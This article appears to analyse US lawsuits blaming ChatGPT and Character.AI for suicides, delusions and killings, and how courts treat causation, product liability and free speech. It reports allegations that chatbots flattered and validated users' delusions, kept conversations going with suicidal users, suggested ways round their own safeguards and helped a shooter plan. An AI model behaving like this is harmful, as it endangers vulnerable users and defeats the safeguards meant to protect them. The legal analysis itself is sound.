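# What lawsuits over chatbot-linked harms can reveal about model behaviour and causation

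## The lawsuits and what the plaintiffs must prove

OpenAI's ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, runs on a large language model, a system that learns from a great deal of text how to produce plausible replies. Since October 2024, families and users have gone to American courts to sue chatbot makers, mainly OpenAI and the smaller company Character.AI, over suicides, delusions and killings that followed long conversations with the software. Eight state attorneys general also announced suits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

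The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving causation. Before a court can hold a company liable for a death, it has to decide what would have happened to the user without the model's replies. A chat log, the stored record of the user's messages and the model's replies, can establish what the model wrote, but the court cannot answer the causal question from the log alone.

### The main cases

Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful death suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in October 2024, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI lets people create and talk to artificial characters. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Setzer had sexualised conversations with one drawn from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed some of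 the technology. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle her case and others brought by families in several states. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability.

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first such case against OpenAI, *Raine v. OpenAI*, on 26 August 2025. They sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT had become a "confidant and therapist", and that OpenAI had the means to detect and stop dangerous conversations but used them only for things like requests for copyrighted material (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing that November, it attributed Adam's actions to his misuse of the platform (Kang, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't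 Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, 2025).

Two organisations that specialise in suing technology companies, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits on 6 November 2025. Four concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). In the other three, Jacob Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks allege psychological injury. In a memorandum that accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which later brought the cases together, the lawyers allege that these seven cases and *Raine* all involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. They also blame the same features in each case: a memory that stored intimate details, a human-like manner, round-the-clock availability, a push to keep the conversation going, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter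 or validate the user regardless of truth or safety.

That memorandum is advocacy, so it is a reliable guide to what the plaintiffs claim but to very little else. It uses the phrase "ChatGPT caused harms" as though someone had already proved them. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presents it with a warning that the memorandum is partisan.

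Nobody died in *Brooks v. OpenAI*. Brooks, 48, subscribed to the paid version of ChatGPT and alleges that it caused a delusional disorder, according to the amended complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025). He can testify about his own state of mind, and doctors for both sides can examine him. OpenAI also can't argue, as it can in a suicide case, that a deliberate final act came between the conversations and the injury. The remaining questions are whether talking to a chatbot can make a person delusional and whether it did so here.

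Two further suits concern the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, and his mother, Suzanne Adams, 83. In August 2025 Soelberg killed her and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. That December her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped to direct them at her, as Fortune (2025) reported. The case is called *First County Bank v. OpenAI*, after the estate's executor. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court the same month, blaming the same conversations with ChatGPT.

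### California's coordinated proceeding

California lets a single judge take charge of separate lawsuits that share a question of fact or law. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for this in November 2025. Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it for twelve cases from four counties in an order dated 3 February. The cases are now grouped as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431, and include *Raine*, the seven November suits and the bank's suit for Adams.

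OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raine family and First County Bank opposed it. Delay is one reason a plaintiff with a head start might object. Murphy's order froze all twelve cases until a trial judge took over, and barred new motions over evidence or the adequacy of the complaints in the meantime. The two sides still had to keep discussing disputes about evidence either had already requested from the other.

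In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the pretrial work for similar suits, but each suit keeps its own facts and outcome. The judge rules once on a legal argument the suits share, and lawyers can question an OpenAI engineer once for all of them. Judges often also choose one or two representative cases for an early trial, called a bellwether trial, whose result helps the parties estimate what the other cases are worth.

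Coordinating lawsuits over one company's chatbot implies nothing about whether it harmed any particular user. California courts can coordinate suits even over different products from different makers. In the leading precedent, *McGhan Medical Corp. v. Superior Court* (1992), the trial-level judge had refused to coordinate some 600 suits over breast implants because the implants, designs, warnings and injuries all differed. The appeal court overruled that refusal because shared preparation would save effort despite the differences.

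The proceeding has grown quickly, though counts differ. In January the plaintiffs had listed a thirteenth case, which Murphy left out because the court had no sign that they had given proper notice of it. That probably explains the figure of 13 in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In March the Judicial Council, which administers the state's courts, coordinated an initial batch of ten, according to *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (Mealey's, 2026). *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by a hearing on 24 July, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. The latest count is 33, published on 1 December by a local news site, The San Francisco Focal, in *Lebanese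 Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

The Lebanese family in that headline are the parents of Mathias Habib, who was 15 when he died by suicide in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) stress that he had no history of mental illness, and they filed his case alongside two from adults who allege that ChatGPT brought on psychosis. The lawyers first won coordination by arguing that every plaintiff used the same version of the same product. That argument may be harder to apply to Habib, because companies replace their models often and he died more than five months after the lawyers had filed the last of the first eight suits.

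Judge Ethan P. Schulman now presides. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he approved four co-lead lawyers, one liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to avoid undue disagreement or delay. A central dispute before him is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has argued in court filings that it is a service, which would place it outside product liability law. The families reply that the company made design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and that those choices are defects like any other. Press coverage up to 1 December 2026 mentions no ruling on that dispute and no trial date. The court's docket may hold orders that no reporter has covered, but Swift said in July that the litigation could last for years.

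*Lyons v. OpenAI* is proceeding separately in federal court. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the case or pause it under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows a federal court to step aside when a parallel state case will resolve the same dispute. He refused on 13 April. He acknowledged that the state and federal suits share defendants and legal claims, but saw "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle the federal one, as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. A jury could find that GPT-4o encourages delusions and violence towards others in a way that caused Adams's death without finding that it encourages delusions and self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's, or the reverse. Seeborg made a similar point about warnings, saying that the company's duty to warn depends on what it knew or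 should have known, and that it may have known more about the risk of suicide than about the risk to a user's mother.

Seeborg's ruling concerns only whether one court should wait for another, but it is an early sign of how finely a judge may divide questions of causation. One man's conversations over the same months can raise two separate causal questions.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the suits combine two kinds of claim. To prove negligence, the plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. The families in the four November suits over deaths try to shorten the argument about duty by alleging that OpenAI broke a criminal statute, California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Lawyers call this negligence per se.

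Under strict product liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, only that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the harm. The defect can be a missing warning or a design defect, which is a flaw in the design itself rather than in the making of one copy. The Raines, for example, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Strict liability appeals to plaintiffs because a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose. But it is less certain to be available, because courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes.

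The plaintiffs must prove causation on either route. Even if Schulman ruled that ChatGPT is a product with a defective design, each family would still have to prove that the defect caused its own loss.

The standard of proof is "more likely than not". A jury that thinks the plaintiff's account just over 50 per cent likely should accept it, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. This standard is far below the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial, and also below what most scientists would want before claiming that one thing causes another. A verdict for a family would therefore mean that the jury found causation probable on the evidence it saw, but OpenAI could win simply because the family failed to prove its case.

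The legal terms for causation can be illustrated by a woman who eats raw oysters on Friday and is violently ill on Saturday. General causation is whether a product can cause a given kind of harm in people at all, and raw oysters can make people sick. Specific causation is whether the product caused this plaintiff's harm. The restaurant could dispute this because her son had brought a stomach bug home from school that week. A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, so the oysters are a but-for cause if she would have stayed well had she ordered the soup instead.

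Now suppose she was taking a medicine that lowers stomach acid, which makes such infections easier to catch. She might have stayed well with only the medicine or only the oysters. Under California's test, the oysters must have been a substantial factor, meaning that they contributed more than trivially to the harm. They need not be the only cause, so they can meet the test even though the medicine also contributed. But California's test still generally includes the but-for requirement, so the oysters would not meet it if she would have been just as ill without them.

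Many of the chatbot cases have a counterpart to the medicine, because the defendant can point to depression, isolation or an earlier delusion. Under the substantial factor test, such a vulnerability does not automatically defeat the claim, but it makes the but-for question much harder to answer. Lyons alleges in her complaint that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" Soelberg's relationship with ChatGPT. She also describes him as "more than ready to believe" what it told him, a phrase OpenAI's lawyers are likely to cite against her.

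General causation is harder to prove for chatbots than for oysters. Bad shellfish is known to make people ill, but the claim that conversation with software can bring on psychosis or suicide is new and contested. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users by August 2025. Among that many people, some will die by suicide and some will become delusional in any given week, whatever the software does. The plaintiffs' theory predicts cases in which a person used ChatGPT heavily and then died, but some such cases would occur even if the theory were false.

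### What each stage of a suit tests

A suit begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's factual allegations and legal claims. The defendant can ask the judge to throw it out, through a motion to dismiss in federal court or a demurrer in California. The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to a legal remedy. A ruling that a family's claims "can proceed" therefore doesn't mean that any of the allegations have been proved, though headlines often suggest that the claims have been found to have merit. The plaintiffs' lawyers in California predicted a demurrer in every case, probably arguing that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech.

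Discovery comes next, the stage at which each side can compel the other to hand over documents, data and testimony. It produces most of the evidence that later stages test. In their memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers estimated that the first eight cases would require terabytes of records and sworn interviews with at least 20 company staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. Before discovery, families rely mostly on the logs on a relative's device and whatever the company has chosen to publish about its own testing.

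Expert gatekeeping is a judge's decision, before or during trial, on whether expert testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. In California the governing case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), and the plaintiffs' lawyers called challenges under it "virtually inevitable". This stage may well be decisive, because jurors cannot work out from common experience whether a chatbot can cause a delusional disorder, so a family needs a psychiatrist or an epidemiologist to testify about it. If the judge excludes that expert, the family may be unable to prove causation. The defendant would then ask for summary judgment, in which the judge reads the evidence in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether any reasonable jury could find for them.

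A jury weighs the two accounts against each other only at trial, and most civil suits end before then, usually in a settlement. The parties can settle at any stage and for many reasons, including legal costs, publicity and fear of an unpredictable jury, so a payment is weak evidence about causation. A settlement can also keep material produced in discovery out of public view.

### Where the cases stand

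The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote in November 2025 that no product liability case over harm from a chatbot had gone to trial. Nothing in the coverage up to early December 2026 suggests this has changed.

| Suit | Harm at issue | Court | Furthest point reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old user | Federal, Florida | Some claims survived a motion to dismiss, May 2025; settled in principle, January 2026 |
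| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old user | California, coordinated | OpenAI's response, November 2025; now in pretrial work |
| Seven suits of November 2025, including *Brooks* | Four deaths; psychological injury to three survivors | California, coordinated | Pretrial work |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Killing of Suzanne Adams | California, coordinated | Pretrial work |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI* | Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother and himself | Federal, California | Judge refused to pause or dismiss it, April 2026 |

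*Garcia* made the most visible progress. The Florida judge let the claims of design defect and failure to warn go forward, but the parties settled before the court reached their merits, according to Mondaq's *How generative AI cos can navigate product liability claims*. The same article, from early 2026, reports that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation.

Cases over violence to other people are no further along. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

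In April 2026 a woman in San Francisco alleged that ChatGPT was feeding her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he was using it to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Judges grant such temporary orders to guard against possible harm before the evidence is heard, so Kahn did not have to decide whether the chatbot had caused any harm.

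## The legal link from a design choice to a death

To win a product liability claim over a death, a family must convince the jury that a defect in ChatGPT caused it, not just that ChatGPT did. Suppose a lorry crushes a parked car with faulty brakes, killing the driver inside. He would be alive if he had never bought the car, but his family can't hold the carmaker liable for the brakes because they had nothing to do with his death.

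### Three counterfactuals

Daniel, an invented 19-year-old, talks to a chatbot most nights for five months, mentions several times that he wants to die, and then dies by suicide. His parents claim the chatbot's design was defective because it replied sympathetically and carried on whenever he mentioned dying, when it should have broken off and pressed him to ring a crisis line. They also claim the company should have warned users that long conversations can deepen depression. A jury would test these claims with counterfactuals, which are accounts of what would have happened if one thing had been different.

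The first question is whether Daniel would have lived if he had never had a chatbot. The evidence is mostly about him: his medical records, what his friends noticed, whether he was already getting worse, and how he would otherwise have spent those evenings. If a psychiatrist persuades the jury that he would have rung his sister and lived, the chatbot is a but-for cause of his death. But his parents still haven't connected the death to the defect, because a chatbot that responded faultlessly to every mention of dying might have filled the same evenings, and he still might not have rung his sister.

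To show that a safer design would have prevented Daniel's death, his parents have to specify that design, then prove what the altered chatbot would have written and how Daniel would have reacted. Engineers can test what it would have written by feeding the stored conversation into an altered model, up to the message where Daniel first mentions dying, and running it a few hundred times to see how often the reply includes the crisis line's number. They can't replay the remaining months in the same way, because Daniel wrote his later messages in answer to replies that the altered model might never have produced. No experiment can settle how he would have reacted. If the real chatbot ever gave him the number, what he did next may be the best evidence.

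If the parents argued only that the company should have added a warning, how the model works would hardly matter. They would have to prove that someone would have read the warning, believed it and acted differently. Daniel can't testify, and relatives who say what they would have done have the benefit of hindsight. Some states let a jury presume that people heed adequate warnings. California hasn't adopted that presumption, so families there need evidence of how the particular reader would have responded.

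The answers can also differ in a less obvious way. Daniel might have died without any chatbot but lived with the safer one, if he had told nobody else about his plans and the safer chatbot had shown him the crisis line that night. The Raines' allegation that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations but didn't depends partly on this kind of reasoning. OpenAI could reply that American law seldom requires anyone to rescue a stranger. The family could answer that carmakers have to design for crashes they did not cause, and that a company whose customers confide in its product has a similar duty.

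### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* in May 2025. Assuming Megan Garcia's allegations were true, Conway let every claim proceed except the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia herself.

Character.AI argued that product liability law did not apply because its app was a service. Florida's rule on strict liability comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, which gives examples of products (a car, a water heater, a chair) but does not define the term. Courts have generally refused to treat words, images and ideas as products, and they disagree about whether social media apps are products. Conway drew on a Florida case against the ride-hailing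 company Lyft, in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea it conveyed.

Conway made the same distinction between content and design. Garcia's complaints about content concerned things such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Her complaints about design were that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects like these, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. She wrote that even if the conversations ultimately harmed Sewell Setzer, they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

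That causal claim looks much weaker when one considers each defect separately. The app was rated 12 and over at the time, so a check that enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. A filter for indecent content would have removed the sexual conversations but probably not his last exchange with a character, which was affectionate but not sexual. A reporting button would have helped only if somebody had used it. The human mannerisms are a more plausible cause, because Garcia alleges that her son did not understand that the character wasn't real. She would still have needed evidence that a less lifelike character would have influenced him less. Conway did not have to resolve any of this, since a plausible allegation is enough at that stage.

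Conway said more about causation in the claim over missing warnings. Under Florida law, the lack of a warning must be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. A plaintiff who ignored the warning label or already knew the risk cannot meet that requirement. Character.AI's founders objected that Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's devices, used parental controls or habitually read software warnings. Conway knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead this. She accepted Garcia's allegation that, had she known the dangers, she would have kept her son off the app and looked for other help.

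Some facts would have made that allegation harder to prove at trial. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, asks whether Garcia ever used the service, since otherwise she might not have seen a warning on it. According to her complaint, Setzer's parents did not know what the app was really like, and his therapist, who did not know he used it, blamed social media. But his parents had taken him to that therapist, and they confiscated his phone a few days before he died, so they would probably have acted on a warning if one had reached them. A notice inside the app, however, might have reached only their son.

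Conway did not rule on whether his suicide broke the causal chain. She held that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because Character.AI had created a foreseeable risk by releasing its product and was in a position to control that risk. She relied partly on an allegation that, before the founders left Google, employees there had worried that users of an earlier model would "ascribe too much meaning" to its text.

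### The free-speech objection

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. Character.AI said that its users had a right to receive the characters' words, and Conway agreed that the company could assert that right for them. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social networks, which have First Amendment protection, without explaining how they were alike. Conway also quoted a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its moderation to a large language model. Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected, though headlines later made her ruling sound like a finding that it is not.

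Goldman, a law professor, thinks the judge was plainly wrong to question whether there was any speech, because stringing words together is speech. He argues that a judge could reasonably ask who the speaker is. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, makes a similar complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and calls her analysis "cursory". FIRE wanted an immediate appeal, and its lawyers warned in their *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new medium shape the law for later ones. The parties settled before any appeal court had decided the point.

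Goldman also disputes the distinction between design and expression. He argues that describing a defect in such an app means describing what the app does, which is produce expression. He adds that a missing feature cannot be a defect if the Constitution forbids the government to require it, as he says it does with age checks. But Garcia's lawyers had argued, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, that age checks and obscenity filters are not speech, and that requiring them would not change how the company offered whatever speech there was.

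Goldman's age-check example is weaker than it was. In June 2025, a month after Conway's order, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages. Companion chatbots differ from pornographic websites, but it is no longer safe to assume that the Constitution rules out every age-check requirement.

His larger point is stronger, particularly against the suits over GPT-4o. An age check or an account lock works the same way whatever the chatbot writes, but a family that calls the model sycophantic is saying that it should have written different words. In the social media trials, plaintiffs can try to separate a platform's features from posts that other people wrote. But OpenAI's training choices reach the user through the text, so no expert can measure the effect of the sycophancy separately from the words. The families' best answer may be that they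 object to a tendency across thousands of replies, whatever the subject, and not to any opinion ChatGPT expressed. A court that accepted this would still need proof that the tendency, and not one especially damaging reply, caused the death.

### Suicide as an intervening act

A but-for cause can be too remote for liability. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a case in which a defendant failed to warn a man about the dangers of old tyres. A blowout in 2004 left him needing a mobility scooter, and in 2011 a driver who failed to give way killed him as he rode it over a crossing. Had he been warned about the tyres, he might never have been on the scooter. But the court held that the failure to warn was not the proximate cause of his death, because nobody could have foreseen the second accident and the driver's negligence had caused it more directly.

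Courts have traditionally treated a suicide like that driver's negligence, as a superseding cause, which is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. They reasoned that the person freely chose to die. Bernabe (2026), who writes about tort law, notes that many states still apply this "suicide rule", which could defeat a family's claim even if the family had proved everything else.

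California has long recognised an exception. In *Tentative Ruling* (Crowley, 2022), a trial judge explains that a defendant can be liable if its negligence gave the person an uncontrollable impulse to die, because an involuntary act is not independent of the negligence that led to it. The leading case is *Tate v. Canonica*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 1960. A widow and her children alleged that the defendants' threats and accusations had led to Justin Tate's suicide. The court said that someone who intends to cause serious distress can be liable for a resulting suicide even if the victim could have resisted the impulse, but someone who is merely negligent can be liable only if the victim could not resist it.

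The chatbot suits mainly allege negligence and defective design, so the stricter test could defeat them. In the California Court of Appeal's *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), the parties disputed a jury instruction under which the defendant was not liable for the death if the person understood the act and had "the power to control it". A long chat log could weaken a family's case under this test, because a jury may see months of lucid messages about dying as deliberation. The family's psychiatrist would then have to explain why the messages are consistent with an impulse the user could not control.

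Another exception depends on a special relationship. A hospital that has charge of a patient and has reason to expect self-harm must take reasonable care to prevent it. A husband and children sued on that basis in *Vistica v. Presbyterian Hospital* (1967), a California Supreme Court case. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church*, the parents of a 24-year-old sued four pastors for failing to prevent his suicide, and the same court refused to extend the duty to untrained counsellors. OpenAI can cite *Nally* to argue that if a pastor who counsels a suicidal man in person has no duty to prevent his death, a software company has none either, even if the user thought of ChatGPT as a therapist.

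The families can answer that the pastors had only failed to prevent a death, whereas ChatGPT allegedly helped cause one. Conway's order follows this reasoning under Florida law. Garcia conceded that Character.AI never had physical custody of her son, and Conway found no legal authority for treating control over the app as a substitute for custody. Conway instead based the duty on the risk the company had created.

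Foreseeability offers a third way round the suicide rule. If the danger of suicide is the reason the defendant should have been careful, it makes little sense to excuse the defendant because a suicide happened. Horvitz & Levy, another law firm, describes a California appeal over a man who died by suicide at a care facility after a psychologist had judged that he was not suicidal. The jury put 65 per cent of the fault on the facility and 35 per cent on the man, and awarded his mother $3.9 million. The appeal court upheld the verdict even though the trial judge had refused to tell the jury that suicide could be a superseding cause. Dividing fault in this way lets a jury hold a company partly responsible for a death.

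Recent decisions have extended the foreseeability approach to sellers. In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, the families of four people who ended their lives sued Amazon for selling those people the product they used. A lower appeal court threw the case out, holding that suicide was a superseding cause. The Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in February 2026, and Bernabe suggests that the ruling, together with one from Nevada, may be part of a trend. A month later, a federal appeal court, the Ninth Circuit (2026), followed *Scott* in *McCarthy v. Amazon*, holding that on the facts alleged, suicide did not bar the claims as a matter of law. It also noted that under Washington's product liability statute, a seller can be liable for negligence even if the product has no defect.

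These rulings don't bind California's courts on California law, and both came before any jury had heard evidence, but they suggest what a judge might look for. Amazon argued that it did not know the buyers were likely to use the product for suicide. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied, in a brief supporting the families, that Amazon collects so much data about its customers that it can predict how they will use what they buy. OpenAI may have far more direct evidence, because some users tell ChatGPT outright that they intend to die. Judges in these cases will probably have to answer the harder question of whether the company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

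### Songs, games and people who urge suicide

For decades, people have sued over deaths they blamed on films, songs and games, and they have mostly lost. Conway's order cites several of these suits. In *Watters v. TSR*, a mother blamed the role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide. In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, another mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son. In *James v. Meow Media*, relatives of the victims of a school shooting sued the makers of games, films and websites. The courts declined to treat the ideas in these works as products. In the California case *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old blamed his suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's music. The appeal court found that the First Amendment protected the songs and that the musician and his record company could not have foreseen the death. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*,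 from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, recounts how Character.AI relied on this line of cases.

Courts have been much harder on individuals who urge a particular person to die. Massachusetts convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter after her boyfriend's suicide in 2014. She had encouraged him for days and, when he stopped partway, told him to carry on. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019 and rejected her free-speech defence. But in 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court held, in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel*, that the state could punish a man for assisting suicides over the internet but not merely for encouraging or advising them. Both were criminal cases, which require a higher standard of proof than civil suits, so they are only a rough guide to what a family must show when it sues.

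A chatbot conversation is more like Carter's messages than a record. Osbourne sang the same words to everyone and could not know how any listener responded. ChatGPT responds to what one user has just written, and can do so while he is in danger. That makes it easier to link a particular reply to a particular decision, and to argue that the death was foreseeable.

Carter's case differs from OpenAI's in intent. Carter knew what she was asking Conrad Roy to do and wanted him to do it. No OpenAI employee wrote or read the replies to Adam Raine as they appeared, and it would be hard to prove that anybody at the company wanted his death. This seriously weakens the claim that OpenAI broke California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide, but it matters less to claims of negligence or defective design, which don't require an intention to harm. The families therefore do best if a court treats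 the conversation as personal, like Carter's, but judges the company by the ordinary standards for a manufacturer.

### When the user kills someone else

In the two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg, his estate has to address his suicide as an intervening act, while the estate of his mother, Suzanne Adams, has to address his killing of her. Courts have traditionally treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause unless the defendant had reason to expect it. The complaints allege that ChatGPT validated Soelberg's belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the logs confirm this, the person in danger was identifiable from the conversation, which makes the killing easier to foresee than an attack on a stranger.

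Many states, including California and Florida, extend strict liability to bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a defective car, so it matters little that Adams never agreed to use ChatGPT. The warning claim is harder for her estate, because a notice on Soelberg's screen would have helped her only if he had heeded it, and the plaintiffs themselves argue that he was delusional. A chatbot designed not to endorse his suspicions would have depended less on his cooperation, but the estate would still have to prove that this design would have prevented the killing.

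The Florida State University case is less like the suicide suits. In *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, the widow of Tiru Chabba, a food service contractor killed in the April 2025 shooting, sues both OpenAI and the gunman. CyberScoop's *Family of FSU shooting victim sues OpenAI Foundation for negligence* reports that she accuses OpenAI's nonprofit foundation of negligence and alleges that it created a tool the gunman used to help plan the attack. She claims that ChatGPT gave him information about his weapons, when the cafeteria would be busiest and how many victims would attract national attention. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave him only publicly available information, according to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*.

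The defence that the shooter could have found the same facts with a search engine relies on the but-for test. It is a good argument against a claim based on information the chatbot gave him, but a much weaker one against a claim based on encouragement. Police records of his prompts suggest, according to CyberScoop, that he also used the chatbot to justify his violent thoughts, and people don't usually get that kind of support from search results. But the widow would have to show that any encouragement changed what he did, and people who plan shootings have often found justifications without help.

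OpenAI's September 2026 motion to dismiss, which Law360 reported, relies mainly on foreseeability and duty. The company has also raised a free speech defense. Chabba's widow responds that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. By early December 2026, the press had reported no ruling.

Foreseeability depends heavily on what people at the company had seen. Families of the victims of a mass shooting in Canada accuse OpenAI of ignoring the shooter's troubling conversations (Miller, 2026, *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*). The San Francisco woman who alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her goes further by pleading negligent entrustment, the theory that applies to someone who lends a car to a known drunk. Her complaint (excerpted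 in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) alleges that she named the man to OpenAI, described the pseudo-clinical reports about her that he was sending to her family and colleagues, and asked the company to intervene. If she can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen further harassment. Her case also raises an unusually simple causal question, which is whether he could have kept producing the reports if OpenAI had closed his account after she complained.

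### The misuse defence in *Raine*

OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, citing terms that bar anyone under 18 from using it without a parent's consent and forbid users to use it for self-harm or get round its safeguards. It also said he had risk factors for suicide before he began using ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how to get round the safeguards.

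The terms of use are weaker evidence than they first appear. California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence only when it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, which shows that it had considered the possibility. The Raines can also ask what would have happened if OpenAI had enforced its age rule and sought their consent. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and Garcia, on her son's behalf, cancelled any agreement he had made with Character.AI.

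A jury could still find that Adam misused ChatGPT in a foreseeable way and reduce the damages to reflect his share of the fault. But OpenAI cannot easily blame the software, because a California statute that took effect in January 2026 bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Under the statute, OpenAI can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

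The 100 or more suggestions that Adam seek help are a better defence, because OpenAI can argue that he had already received the message a safer chatbot would have given him, and that it did not save him. The log weakens the Raines' case if by a safer design they mean a chatbot that mentions a crisis line more often. But it is little evidence of how Adam would have responded to one that ends the conversation or alerts a parent, because by their account ChatGPT kept talking to him each time.

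## General causation: how drug litigation decides whether a product can cause harm

Arguing over Adam Raine's conversations makes sense only if a chatbot can contribute to a suicide, and OpenAI does not have to concede that it can. If the families cannot produce admissible evidence of general causation, a judge could end all their suits at once without reading the chat logs.

Families who sued over acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol (paracetamol in Britain), alleged that taking it in pregnancy had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. The two sides agreed to argue about general causation first and the individual children later. The trial judge then excluded all five of the families' experts and ruled for the companies in about 550 cases. In July 2026 the Second Circuit, a federal appeal court in New York, revived the litigation. *Rutledge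 v. Walgreen Co* (2026) restored three of the experts and left two excluded.

### Measuring an association

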